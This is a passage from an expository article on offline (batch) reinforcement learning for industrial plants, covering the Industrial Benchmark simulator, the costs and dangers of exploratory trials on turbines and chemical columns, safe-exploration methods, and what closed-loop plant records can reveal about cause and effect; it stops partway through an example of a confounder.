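# Learned system models in place of exploration in industrial reinforcement learning

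## Basic terms and the Industrial Benchmark

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Usually, the program tries an action, receives a reward, and over many trials learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have applied it to gas turbines, chemical reactors, factory heating networks and other industrial plants, mostly hoping to save energy and reduce wear. Trial and error is poorly suited to such plants because a bad trial can damage expensive equipment.

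One way around the problem is to fit a model, often a neural network, to records the plant has already produced, and to train the new controller on the model instead of on the plant. Mistakes during training then do no harm to the plant. But the controller can learn only from those records, and no set of records covers everything a plant could do. Much of the research in this field therefore concerns how far one can safely use records made under one controller to infer what the plant would do under another.

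### The control loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water temperature in a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a command. Actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry out the command, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the response. Human operators watch the process on screens and can change the setpoints. Loops are often nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A database called a historian stores the measurements.

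Industrial plants almost always have a control system in place before a learned controller is introduced. The lowest level is usually a PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A layer of hand-written rules often sits above it.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, the high-temperature heating network of a research factory. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make both heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a storage tank can store or release heat. Fixed rules determine what runs when. The learned controller overrides only these top-level decisions, while local controls still handle the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range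 (45 to 85 °C during production), the fixed rules take over until it returns.

### The reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, which last three minutes in the heating network. At each step the plant is in some *state*, which is everything about it that affects its future. For the heating network this includes tank temperatures, which units are running and for how long, heat demand and energy prices. The controller then picks an *action*. Each of the three heat producers can be off or run at one of two temperature settings, and the storage tank can discharge, idle or charge, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. After action a, the plant moves from state s to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

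Each action earns a *reward*, a single number that measures how well things went. Here it is the negative of the bill for gas, electricity and maintenance, minus penalties for events such as missing the target temperature or switching a unit on. Process engineers often flip the sign of the reward and minimise it as a cost, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) do in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. A *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps states to actions.

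A single reward can mislead. Running the heat and power units while electricity is expensive, and storing the heat, burns gas now and saves it hours later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *discounted return*,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The choice matters more than it may seem. Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*, planned 50 steps ahead on a simulator and wanted the last of those rewards to carry a quarter of its full weight, which gives γ = 0.25^(1/49), or about 0.972. With three-minute steps, the same γ would shrink a reward one day away to roughly a millionth of its size, and the daily cycle of electricity prices would drop out of the problem. Lademann and colleagues argue that the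 objective for their network should cover at least that cycle.

The *value function* V(s) is the return one can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. A tank just above its lower temperature limit may earn a perfectly good reward this minute and still have a low value, because a shortfall or a burst of expensive heating lies ahead. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The two are linked by

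Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)],

the average, over the possible next states, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the plant ends up. Anyone who knew the action values of the best policy would have the best controller too: in each state, take the action with the highest value.

All this assumes that the controller knows the state, but on a real plant it usually doesn't. Each storage tank in the heating network has three temperature sensors, but hot and cold water form layers, so three readings don't determine how much heat the tank holds. This is called *partial observability*. The standard remedy is to let the policy depend on the history of observations and actions. That history grows with every step, as Bloor and colleagues point out, so practical methods have to truncate or compress it.

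### Records and models

*Exploration* means taking an action to learn its effect rather than because it looks best. For example, an operator of a heating network might charge the storage tank at an hour when the rule-based controller never does, to see how the temperatures respond. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the records. In a heating network, that would be the rule-based controller and any operator who intervened.

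The *batch* is the set of records. Hein and colleagues define it as a set of four-part entries, each containing an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. A week of the heating network's log, at three-minute steps, would yield 3,360 entries, all showing what happened under the existing rules. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody knows the consequences of actions that the behaviour policy did not take in a given state, and with a fixed batch nobody can find out by trying them. *Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy from data that another produced, such as estimating from the rule-based controller's logs what a new schedule for the heat and power units would cost.

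A *system model* is a function, fitted to the batch, that predicts the next observation from recent observations and an action. Given the last half hour of tank temperatures and the command "boiler on", it would predict the temperatures three minutes from now. A *rollout* feeds these predictions back into the model step after step. Rolling the heating model forward by one day takes 480 steps, and any error in an early prediction becomes part of the input to later ones.

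Engineers can also build a simulator by hand from physical equations, and the heating network's controller was trained on one of these. After calibration against measurements, the simulated totals over two days were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters had reached the limits of their allowed ranges, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements. Lademann and colleagues add that manufacturers often do not disclose how their components' internal controls work. Fitting a model to records does not require that knowledge, but the result depends on what the records contain.

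### One batch, many batches, or constant trials

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposes counting how many times the policy that collects the data changes during learning. Each change is a deployment, which in a plant means running a new policy on the equipment before learning has finished. Ordinary learning by trial changes the policy very often. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, does so after every sample and reaches half a million to a million deployments on standard simulated robots. It is still off-policy, because it stores and reuses data from its earlier policies. The term "off-policy" describes whose data an algorithm can use, so an off-policy algorithm may still be collecting more.

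In *batch* or *offline* reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on a fixed batch of data and runs on the plant only after training ends. "Batch" is the older term, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that it can also refer to methods that keep gathering data between updates. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chose "offline" for clarity. Industrial papers mostly kept "batch", using it to mean learning from existing data alone.

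Learning in rounds falls between these extremes. A fixed policy collects a batch of data, training produces a new policy, and the new policy collects the next batch. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, also call this the growing-batch setting. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) of Siemens observe that industrial projects end up working this way anyway, since any deployed controller generates new data. They propose deploying several different controllers in each round, all kept close to what the existing data support, so that the next batch is more varied.

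Learning in few deployments can still take a long time. The method of Matsushima and colleagues learned to control simulated robots from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, each of which collected 100,000 or 200,000 steps. On the heating network, where a step lasts three minutes, a deployment of 100,000 steps would take about seven months, and five would take nearly three years.

### The Industrial Benchmark

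Academic groups seldom get access to plant data, and testing on a power station is slow, costly and risky. Researchers at Siemens therefore wrote a public simulator, the Industrial Benchmark, and much of the work on industrial batch learning has used it for experiments. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016) gave an early specification in *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"*, and Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) gave the full description in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*.

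The controller has three *steerings*: velocity, gain and shift, each between 0 and 100. At every step it proposes a change to each. Velocity can change by at most 1 unit per step, shift by about 5.75 and gain by 10, so crossing the full range takes at least 100 steps for velocity and 10 for gain.

The controller can also observe a setpoint, which it can never change. Here, the setpoint stands for an outside condition, such as the load that the grid demands from a power station or the wind speed at a turbine, rather than a target for a measured quantity. It can stay fixed for a whole run or drift over time, and the simulator behaves noticeably differently at each value. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the setpoint as a value that velocity has to reach, say from 50 to 70. This is a different task, so its results are not comparable with those of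 other work on the benchmark.

The reward is

reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue,

with consumption standing for fuel or power and fatigue for wear. (The 2016 specification has no factor of 3, but its fatigue values are three times larger, so the reward is the same.) The two terms pull against each other. The operating cost that underlies consumption is exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100), where p is the setpoint, v velocity and g gain. With all three at 50 it comes to about 70, and raising velocity to 60 lifts it to about 105. Leaving aside a random amplification, the same move cuts the fatigue part of the reward from about 61 to 50. At this operating point, then, the extra speed costs more than it saves.

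When velocity starts to rise, fatigue falls at once, but the extra operating cost reaches the consumption reading 5 to 9 steps later, spread over those steps with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Hein and colleagues compare this delayed effect to the heating process during combustion. For the first five steps, the records show falling fatigue and no extra operating cost, so a learner that judged actions by their immediate reward would wrongly conclude that the move is beneficial overall.

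Noise adds to the difficulty because its size depends on the state. The random error on consumption has a standard deviation of 1 plus 2% of the underlying value, so readings are noisiest when consumption is highest. Fatigue also has random spikes, and under some settings it can escalate.

A complete description of the simulator's state needs at least 20 variables, but the controller observes only six: the setpoint, the three steerings, consumption and fatigue. Nine of the 14 hidden variables are the operating costs of the last nine steps, which can be computed from a log of past setpoints, velocities and gains. Three more describe a hidden cycle that depends on shift and the setpoint. Their update rules contain no randomness, so a long enough history determines them too. The last two govern fatigue and involve random draws, so a controller can only estimate them.

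The hidden cycle also adds a penalty to consumption that varies between about −25 and +31, and a controller keeps this penalty low by keeping shift moving. In the fixed-setpoint experiments of Hein and colleagues, the best pattern at setpoint 100 was for shift to swing 20 units either side of 70, repeating every 24 steps. A controller that settles at a fixed operating point, as most conventional controllers are designed to do, therefore cannot be optimal.

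As its designers state, the benchmark copies the difficulties of industrial systems rather than any particular plant. They do intend the search for a good policy to resemble finding valve settings for a gas turbine or blade angles for a wind turbine. The 2016 paper acknowledges that any such simulator may be too easy, or hard in ways that real plants are not. The benchmark does omit some real difficulties. Its reward formula is known exactly and every quantity in it can be read off, while Lademann and colleagues had to find weights for objectives, such as security of supply, that have no natural price. The simulator's equations also stay fixed, whereas real energy converters slowly lose efficiency and factories add new equipment. A method that fails on the benchmark probably has a problem with delay, noise or hidden state, but success does not show that a method can run a turbine.

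### Random data and realistic data

Hein and colleagues define two ways of producing a batch. In the first, actions are random. For each of ten setpoints (10, 20, ..., 100), the simulator starts with all steerings at 50 and runs for 1,000 steps, which gives 10,000 entries in total. Repeating the procedure gives larger batches, such as the 100,000 entries Hein and colleagues used in their comparison. Random actions operate the system poorly but produce informative data, because they move each steering in both directions regardless of the circumstances.

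In the second setting, the data come from a safe but suboptimal controller with a little randomness, and the task is to improve on that controller. The designers call this setting more realistic, because industry seldom runs a fully random policy on a real system. It is also harder in one respect, because large parts of the state space never appear in the batch.

Later work has built several versions of such batches. *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2022) uses a random policy and a cautious one that keeps velocity and gain in a middle range. The cautious policy earned a higher reward (−216 against −247), but its data covered a narrower range. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generated batches of 100,000 samples from three baseline controllers with varying amounts of exploration, and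 *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says where those files are publicly available.

One of the standard baselines always steers velocity, gain and shift back towards 50, the middle of their ranges. Najib and colleagues add 33% randomness to it. At setpoint 50 this works well for shift, because the best swing is centred on 50. At setpoint 100 the centre moves to 70, and the baseline's data would cover that region only when shift passes through it on the way back to 50.

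## Why random actions are kept off a running plant

Random actions are an easy way to get varied data in a simulator, but on a plant each one affects real equipment and real product. Bloor and colleagues write that exploration in process engineering may be prohibitively expensive, dangerous or impractical. Engineers have already met most of these problems when disturbing a plant on purpose to measure how it responds. Some of those tests have gone wrong, even though they are usually much gentler than a learning algorithm's trials.

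### What a trial can cost

The most obvious risk is damage. Many gas turbines burn a lean mixture of fuel and air to limit pollution, and fluctuations in either flow can set off strong vibrations in the combustion chamber. These vibrations can damage parts, force a shutdown and, in extreme cases, shake the machine apart. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Simulations could help head off billion-dollar problem* puts their cost at a billion dollars a year. Fuel and air flow are also among the first things a learning controller would vary.

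Automatic shutdowns, known as trips, protect a turbine from the worst damage, but they also stop power production and age the machine. According to TWI's *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, a trip from full load uses up as much of the machine's cyclic life (the number of heating and cooling cycles its parts can stand) as eight normal starts. Ten such trips during learning would therefore use up as much as 80 starts. Exploration can also wear out a turbine without tripping it, since running at peak load rather than base load has a more than six-fold effect on blade life.

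In a chemical plant, the more likely loss is spoiled product. *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification* (Zhu, 2002) describes a test on a deethanizer, a distillation column that separates ethane and lighter gases from heavier ones. To get data for a model, engineers switched the column's inputs at random between two levels for 55 hours. They had chosen the size of the moves in a preliminary test, but it turned out to be too large. One temperature inside the column, which normally should stay within 6 °C, ranged over about 20 °C. At one point it climbed so high that an operator had to step in, and the correction cut the steam to a very low level. Later the column flooded, with liquid building up inside instead of draining, and more of the heavier gases ended up in the light product.

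The test data were also of little use. The engineers removed the data recorded during the flooding and fitted models to the rest, but the resulting controller performed poorly. They had to repeat the test, this time with the temperature under automatic control.

A plant test can push product out of specification even when engineers have a forecast of its effects, which an algorithm learning from scratch lacks. *Novel Plant Test for MPC*, by Kothare and Mandler, describes a test at the gas company Air Products in which a critical output had to stay above 99.5% to meet its specification. A simple model predicted that the planned moves would bring the output close to that limit after about 5,250 minutes, or three and a half days. The engineers made slightly larger moves than the model indicated, to get a clearer response, and the output fell below the limit at about that time.

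The last problem is time. After a change to one of its inputs, a large plant may take hours to settle, and engineers can't judge the full effect until it does. Kothare and Mandler cite a training course that recommends 15 to 20 moves for each input, each held for half the settling time on average. This gives their rule of thumb:

test time = (8 to 10) × number of inputs × settling time.

For ten inputs and a settling time of 12 hours, that comes to 40 to 50 days. Kothare and Mandler say that one to two months is common in some of their applications, and that tests this long often make a project uneconomic. For a large unit such as a crude oil distillation plant, Zhu gives 15 to 20 days, with staff working around the clock. Kothare and Mandler save 85 to 90% of the time by moving many inputs at once, but all of these tests typically aim only for a linear model that holds near the plant's usual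 operating point.

In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) judge that reinforcement learning by trial directly on an industrial plant, starting from a random policy, would take a prohibitive amount of data.

A learner that picks actions at random ignores the precautions control engineers take in their own tests. Engineers try to keep these tests "plant-friendly", which for Lee, Rivera and Mittelmann (2003) means using a test signal that is as short as possible, keeps actuators away from their limits, keeps each move within a permitted size and disturbs the controlled variables as little as possible.

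### Danger that the reward does not show

These costs would be easier to avoid if trouble always announced itself. In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out definitions that make clear why it often doesn't. They assume that the reward registers damage when it happens, so a transition (one step of the plant, from state s to s′) is *fatal* if its reward is below some threshold τ. The other definitions build on this one:

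- An action is *fatal* in a state if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee, from there on, that a fatal transition will never occur.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one of its actions is fatal or has some chance of leading to a supercritical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

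A single action can be fatal in a critical state but not in a safe one. Hans and colleagues call a policy *safe* if it always gets from a critical state back to a safe one without a fatal transition and, in safe states, takes only actions that have no chance of leading to a critical state.

The usual exploration methods fail this test. For example, ε-greedy exploration takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the chance of randomly picking a particular action is 1 in 30. If that action is fatal, the learner has about a 97% chance of taking it at least once in 100 visits to the same state.

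To study the problem, Hans and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, wrote a small simulator called BurnSim, based on an actual problem in gas turbine control. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state has two variables, fuel f (from 0 to 1) and humming h. At each step the controller can lower fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. With f′ for the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

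h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

reward = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

and a reward below −1 is fatal. The first term of the reward stands for power output and the second penalises humming above its minimum level of f′/5.

Humming is multiplied by 2f′ at each step, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Fuel can only come down by 0.05 at a time, and until it reaches 0.5 the humming goes on growing. Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.9 and humming 0.75, and the controller cuts fuel at every step:

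| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.06 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 4.28 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 5.57 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 6.68 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 7.35 | −0.89 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 7.35 | −1.10 |

The eighth step is fatal, and no other policy would have avoided it. If fuel stays above 0.5, humming grows without limit. If fuel comes down, it has to pass through every intermediate level, and any extra step above 0.5 adds to the humming. Cutting fuel at once is therefore the best the controller can do, so the starting state is supercritical despite its excellent reward of 3.23.

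With humming at 0.73 instead of 0.75, the same emergency cut would lower the reward to −0.99 at worst, and the turbine would survive. The rewards of the two starting states differ by less than 0.001, so a controller that used only the current reward could not distinguish them.

A turbine that starts at low fuel can't reach either of these states, because humming also builds up as fuel rises to 0.9. But if it starts from fuel 0.5 and humming 0.1 and the controller raises fuel at every step, it reaches fuel 0.85 with humming 0.98 and a reward of 2.86. It can still recover from there if the controller cuts fuel immediately. A learner that only moved towards higher rewards would raise fuel again, because that brings the reward to 3.14, the highest so far. After that increase, a fatal transition follows within four steps whatever the controller does.

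Random actions can set off a similar trap in the Industrial Benchmark. Its fatigue depends on two hidden variables, one linked to velocity and the other to gain. Normally each decays by 10% a step while small random amounts are added. Once one of them reaches 1.2, it grows by 10% a step instead, up to a cap of 5. In a run of 200 random actions by Hein and colleagues, the gain variable starts this growth somewhere between steps 80 and 90, but the fatigue reading shows only its usual noisy spikes until around step 100, when it jumps to a higher level.

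With the setpoint, velocity and gain all at 50, the jump nearly triples the unamplified fatigue part of the reward, to about 172. To reverse the jump at setpoint 50, gain must rise to about 87 before the hidden gain variable resets, and with velocity still at 50 that would multiply the operating cost by about two and a half. On a real turbine rather than a simulator, the jump would cause wear that the operators noticed ten or more steps too late.

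### When random actions teach little

Some of these drawbacks might be acceptable if random actions reliably produced good data. They do on the Industrial Benchmark, where every step has an informative reward, but they are less reliable on other problems.

In the mountain car, a standard test problem, a car has to get out of a valley, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The reward is 1 at the top of the hill and 0 everywhere else. In *The Recurrent Control Neural Network* (2007), Schaefer, Udluft and Zimmermann wanted 100,000 observations of this problem to train a controller, and found that random actions never reached the top. Every reward in such data is 0, so a learner has no basis for preferring one policy over another.

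Random pushes mostly cancel out. The best solution that Schaefer and colleagues found takes 104 steps, and the pushes must be timed to the car's movement. To get usable data, they had to run a learning algorithm that took a random action half the time and its best-known action the other half. In a simplified version of the problem, where the car holds each decision for five steps, random actions alone were enough.

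Random actions tend to average out on a slow plant, as they do in the mountain car. If a column takes hours to settle and a controller changes its inputs at random every minute, much of the effect is lost before it reaches the product. Test designers therefore hold some moves for longer. Kothare and Mandler, for instance, make the pattern of moves last at least about six settling times before it repeats if they want to capture the plant's slow behaviour in full. Engineers learn more from longer moves, but these also push the plant further from where it normally runs. The deethanizer test failed that way, although there engineers had misjudged the size of the moves rather than their length.

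### Can exploration be made safe?

A controller could still explore if it kept to states from which it has a known way back. Hans and colleagues proposed a method for this that combines three components. The method requires that safe policies exist for the plant and that the plant starts in a safe state.

The *backup policy* brings the plant back to familiar, safe territory. The plant's existing controller can do the job if it is safe. In BurnSim, Hans and colleagues used a simple rule that raises fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. Where no safe controller exists, they learn one from recorded data, but not by maximising the usual return, because a policy with a high return may still pass through dangerous states. They maximise the worst single reward still to come:

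Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ].

The value of an action, Q_min, is the lower of its immediate reward and the worst future reward under the best later actions. If several next states are possible, the formula uses the worst one. For the turbine at fuel 0.9 and humming 0.75, cutting fuel has a Q_min of −1.10, which is below the threshold of −1 and reveals the danger eight steps in advance.

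The *safety function* determines which new actions the controller may try. For a given state and action, it estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the controller took that action once and then switched to the backup policy. Hans and colleagues fit it as a quadratic function of fuel and humming, using examples collected during exploration. It has to extrapolate from these examples because it is used to assess actions that haven't been tried.

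Finally, a *level-by-level search* expands the explored region gradually. The starting state is level 0, and each new state the controller discovers by trying an action is one level higher than the state it came from. New states it reaches while the backup policy is in charge keep the current level. The controller tries every action the safety function allows at one level before moving to the next. To return to states with untried actions, the method also plans paths through the region already explored.

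Hans and colleagues ran this twice in BurnSim, with no fatal transitions. The first run used the hand-written backup rule. The second used a backup policy learned from only 324 transitions recorded under a teacher, and a different way of planning paths. The second run explored a smaller area, which Hans and colleagues attribute to the weaker backup policy, since more actions look unsafe when the backup can rescue fewer situations.

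They then trained controllers on the data from each run. Dynamic programming, which computes values state by state, reached an average reward of 1.164 with data from the first run and 1.132 with data from the second. Neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network to estimate action values from stored transitions, reached 1.166 with both, the highest average reward any policy can achieve.

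The gain over existing practice is large. On its own, the backup rule alternates between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45, which earns an average of about 0.73 once the humming has died down. Holding fuel at 0.5, the highest level at which humming does not grow, earns 1. To reach 1.166, a controller has to raise fuel above 0.5 and lower it again in time. Records of the backup rule alone would contain little about that range, so exploration did reveal something here that the old data could not have shown.

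BurnSim is a very favourable case, though, because it has only two variables, both visible, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designers also know exactly which reward counts as fatal. On the Industrial Benchmark, a safety function would have to estimate the hidden fatigue variables from noisy readings before it could warn of a runaway. Hans and colleagues list random behaviour, high-dimensional states and errors in the safety function as open questions, and they had not tried the method on a real plant.

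The errors in the safety function are perhaps the most serious of these. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the method of Hans and colleagues judges safety by its best estimate of the plant's behaviour and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. For example, a valve might sometimes stick, and the engineers might think it equally likely that moving it back and forth always frees it or never does. A model that averages the two possibilities gives every attempt a 50% chance of success, so a controller that keeps trying seems certain to free the valve eventually. But there is a 50% chance that the valve stays stuck forever.

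Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that, whenever exploration stops, some policy can return the system to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, averaged over all the models that might be true. Even deciding whether such an exploration policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rules out some safe exploration. They tested the method on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a map of Martian terrain.

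Recent methods combine a backup policy with an allowance for uncertainty. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a new policy run as long as the safety penalty so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the penalty still to come under the backup policy, stays within a set limit. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The estimate is higher where the learned model's predictions are more uncertain. Wendl, As and colleagues prove that this method stays within the limit with high probability throughout learning, and they tested it on physical hardware and in simulation. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a related approach that checks each plan against several plausible models at once. They have tried it on a robot, but still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge.

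The guarantee of Wendl and colleagues also rests on conditions that a plant operator might struggle to check. The backup policy has to be safe under every model consistent with what is known at the start, and the model's uncertainty estimates have to be right. The budget limits an average cost over many possible runs, and Bloor and colleagues warn that such limits are typically not enough for engineering systems, where each run has to stay within bounds. Wendl and colleagues obtain their backup policy from a simulator or from recorded data, so even this kind of exploration may begin with learning a controller from a fixed batch.

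## What plant records reveal about cause and effect

A fixed batch of data normally comes from a plant that was already under control, and good control makes the records uninformative. The controller keeps temperatures and pressures near their setpoints, so most entries describe the same few operating points. It also computes its actions from the measurements, so an action always appears with the conditions that prompted it. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that such data are so common because plants log measurements around the clock for safety and monitoring, and switching off the controller for an experiment would cost too much.

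Only a small share of a plant's records may be usable. An automatic search covered 37 months of records from a chemical plant, with more than a billion samples from 195 control loops. It kept stretches in which a setpoint or a manual command moved and the measurement responded, which made up about 1.45% of the samples. Most of the rest came from loops running steadily.

Control engineers call fitting models to measured data *system identification*, or *closed-loop identification* if a controller was running when the data were recorded. Since the 1970s they have studied what such data can determine, mostly for linear models. If the data can't distinguish between two linear plants, then training a neural network that can represent both won't reveal which is correct. Proofs that the data do identify a linear plant don't necessarily apply to neural networks, because a network can also represent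 many other plants that fit the data.

### Two plants with the same records

Let x be the amount by which a temperature differs from its setpoint, and u the controller's action. Suppose the next value of x is

x′ = ax + bu,

where a is the share of the deviation that would remain without any action, and b is the effect of one unit of action. If the controller always applies u = −0.8x, then x′ = (a − 0.8b)x, and the records depend only on the combination a − 0.8b. Two quite different plants can share the same value:

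| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| b | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| x′ under the recorded rule, u = −0.8x | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| x′ without control | 0.9x | 1.3x |
| x′ under a new rule, u = −3x | −0.6x | −1.7x |

In the records, every deviation halves at each step on both plants. With the controller off, plant A would slowly return to its setpoint and plant B would move further and further from it. Under the new rule, a deviation of 1 °C shrinks to less than 0.1 °C within five steps on plant A, but on plant B it swings back and forth and grows to about 14 °C.

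Any pair with a = 0.5 + 0.8b fits equally well. One such pair is a = −0.3 and b = −1, which would mean that raising u lowers the temperature, so the records don't determine even the direction of the action's effect.

*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) applies the same algebra to a plant with random disturbances and reaches the same result. The disturbances make x vary more, but u still follows x exactly. Knowing the controller's rule doesn't help separate a from b either, but if a is known, b can be calculated from the combination.

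Testing the model on data held back from training, the usual precaution in machine learning, wouldn't catch the error either. The held-back data come from the same controller, so models of plant A and plant B would make identical predictions on them. As Gustavsson and colleagues point out, whether the data suffice can also depend on how many past values influence the plant. Engineers can't confirm that number from the data alone, so they need some knowledge of the plant from another source.

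### When records made under control are enough

To separate a from b, something has to move the action in a way that x does not dictate. The technical term for enough movement is *persistent excitation*. A signal u is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values,

w₁u(t−1) + w₂u(t−2) + … + wₙu(t−n),

stays at zero, except when all the weights are zero. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. So does a single step, since one isolated change disappears in the long-run average. A sine wave has order 2, while a signal that switches at random between two levels satisfies the condition for every n.

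The required order depends on the model, and Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković derive it for several kinds of linear model in *Informative data*. One such model predicts the next measurement from the last three measurements and the last three actions. If the controller reacts only to the current error, the setpoint must be exciting of order 3, so a single sine wave is not enough. If the controller also uses the accumulated error, the required order falls to 2. With a sufficiently complex controller, the setpoint need not move at all, because the plant's random disturbances supply the variation.

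More complex models therefore need more varied data, and engineers sometimes choose models far more complex than the plant. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2007) mention an industrial case in which someone fitted a 40th-order model to a plant that a simple integrator with a time delay described much better.

Setpoint changes are the most common source of useful variation. With a setpoint r, the example controller becomes u = 0.8(r − x), where x is now the temperature measured from a fixed level. Raising r by 1 °C raises the next temperature by 0.4 °C on plant A and by 0.8 °C on plant B, so a single change is enough to distinguish the two plants.

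In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang measured the benefit of a setpoint step on a simulated heated tank with a true time constant of 200 seconds. They ran the tank for 5,000 seconds, with and without one step halfway through, and repeated this 100 times for each sampling interval. The estimated time constants had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds with the step and 90 seconds without it. The 90-second figure understates the spread because Shardt and Huang had first discarded estimates above 400 seconds, all of which came from runs without the step.

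Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009) show in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* that exciting only some of the setpoints can be enough to identify a plant with many loops, contrary to a common belief among engineers. Leskens and Van den Hof write in *Closed-loop identification of multivariable processes with part of the inputs controlled* that many industrial processes also have some inputs outside the feedback.

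A test signal added to the controller's output works too. Gustavsson and colleagues compare two experiments on how the rudder of a supertanker in the Indian Ocean affects its heading. One lasted 78 minutes, with no autopilot running. In the other, which lasted 59 minutes, an autopilot steered while the experimenters added disturbances to the rudder. The two models were similar and about equally accurate, although the variance of the heading was only a quarter as large with the autopilot on. Data from a controlled plant are therefore not inherently worse, provided that something independent moves the actions.

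Old records may also contain a change of controller. If engineers at plant A once reduced the controller's gain from 0.8 to 0.6, the records give two equations:

a − 0.8b = 0.5

a − 0.6b = 0.6

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 0.5, and then a = 0.9. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably different controllers are enough for any linear plant with as many inputs as measured outputs. A plant with three inputs and one output requires four controllers.

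Finally, a known delay can help. Suppose the action takes one extra step to reach the temperature. Then

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ₋₁ = axₜ − 0.8bxₜ₋₁,

and a and b multiply different measurements, so ordinary disturbances are enough to tell them apart. This works only if engineers know that xₜ₋₁ has no influence of its own. If it has, its effect and that of the delayed action merge again. The logging interval matters as well. On the simulated tank, which had a delay of 30 seconds, Shardt and Huang got accurate estimates without a setpoint change only for sampling intervals of up to 30 seconds. An archive that keeps one value a minute would have lost that information.

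Even with enough variation, the wrong fitting method can give the wrong answer. If a disturbance warms the tank and the controller responds by cutting the heat, the records show low heat together with a warm tank. A method that ignores the disturbance will attribute some of the warmth to the cut. An exercise from Linköping University with 10,000 simulated measurements shows how large this error can be. A model with the correct structure for the plant but no model of the disturbances was very different from the true system, while one that included the disturbances was very close. A third method, spectral analysis, produced a false peak in the plant's response, with a low uncertainty estimate.

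### Causes missing from the records

In that exercise the controller reacts only to signals in the data. Human operators also react to things nobody records, such as a noise, a smell, a phone call from another department or the weather forecast. Statisticians call an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome a *confounder*.

As an example, imagine a heating network in a factory whose doors stand open for deliveries half of the time. Open doors cool the buffer tank by 6 °C over an hour, and running the boiler for that hour warms it by 4 °C. The operator can see the doors and runs the boiler in 90% of the hours when they are open, but in only 10% of the others. The log does not include the doors. The average temperature changes are:

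| | Doors open | Doors closed | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler on | −2 °C | +4 °C | −1.4 °C |
| Boiler off | −6 °C | 0 °C | −0.6 °C |

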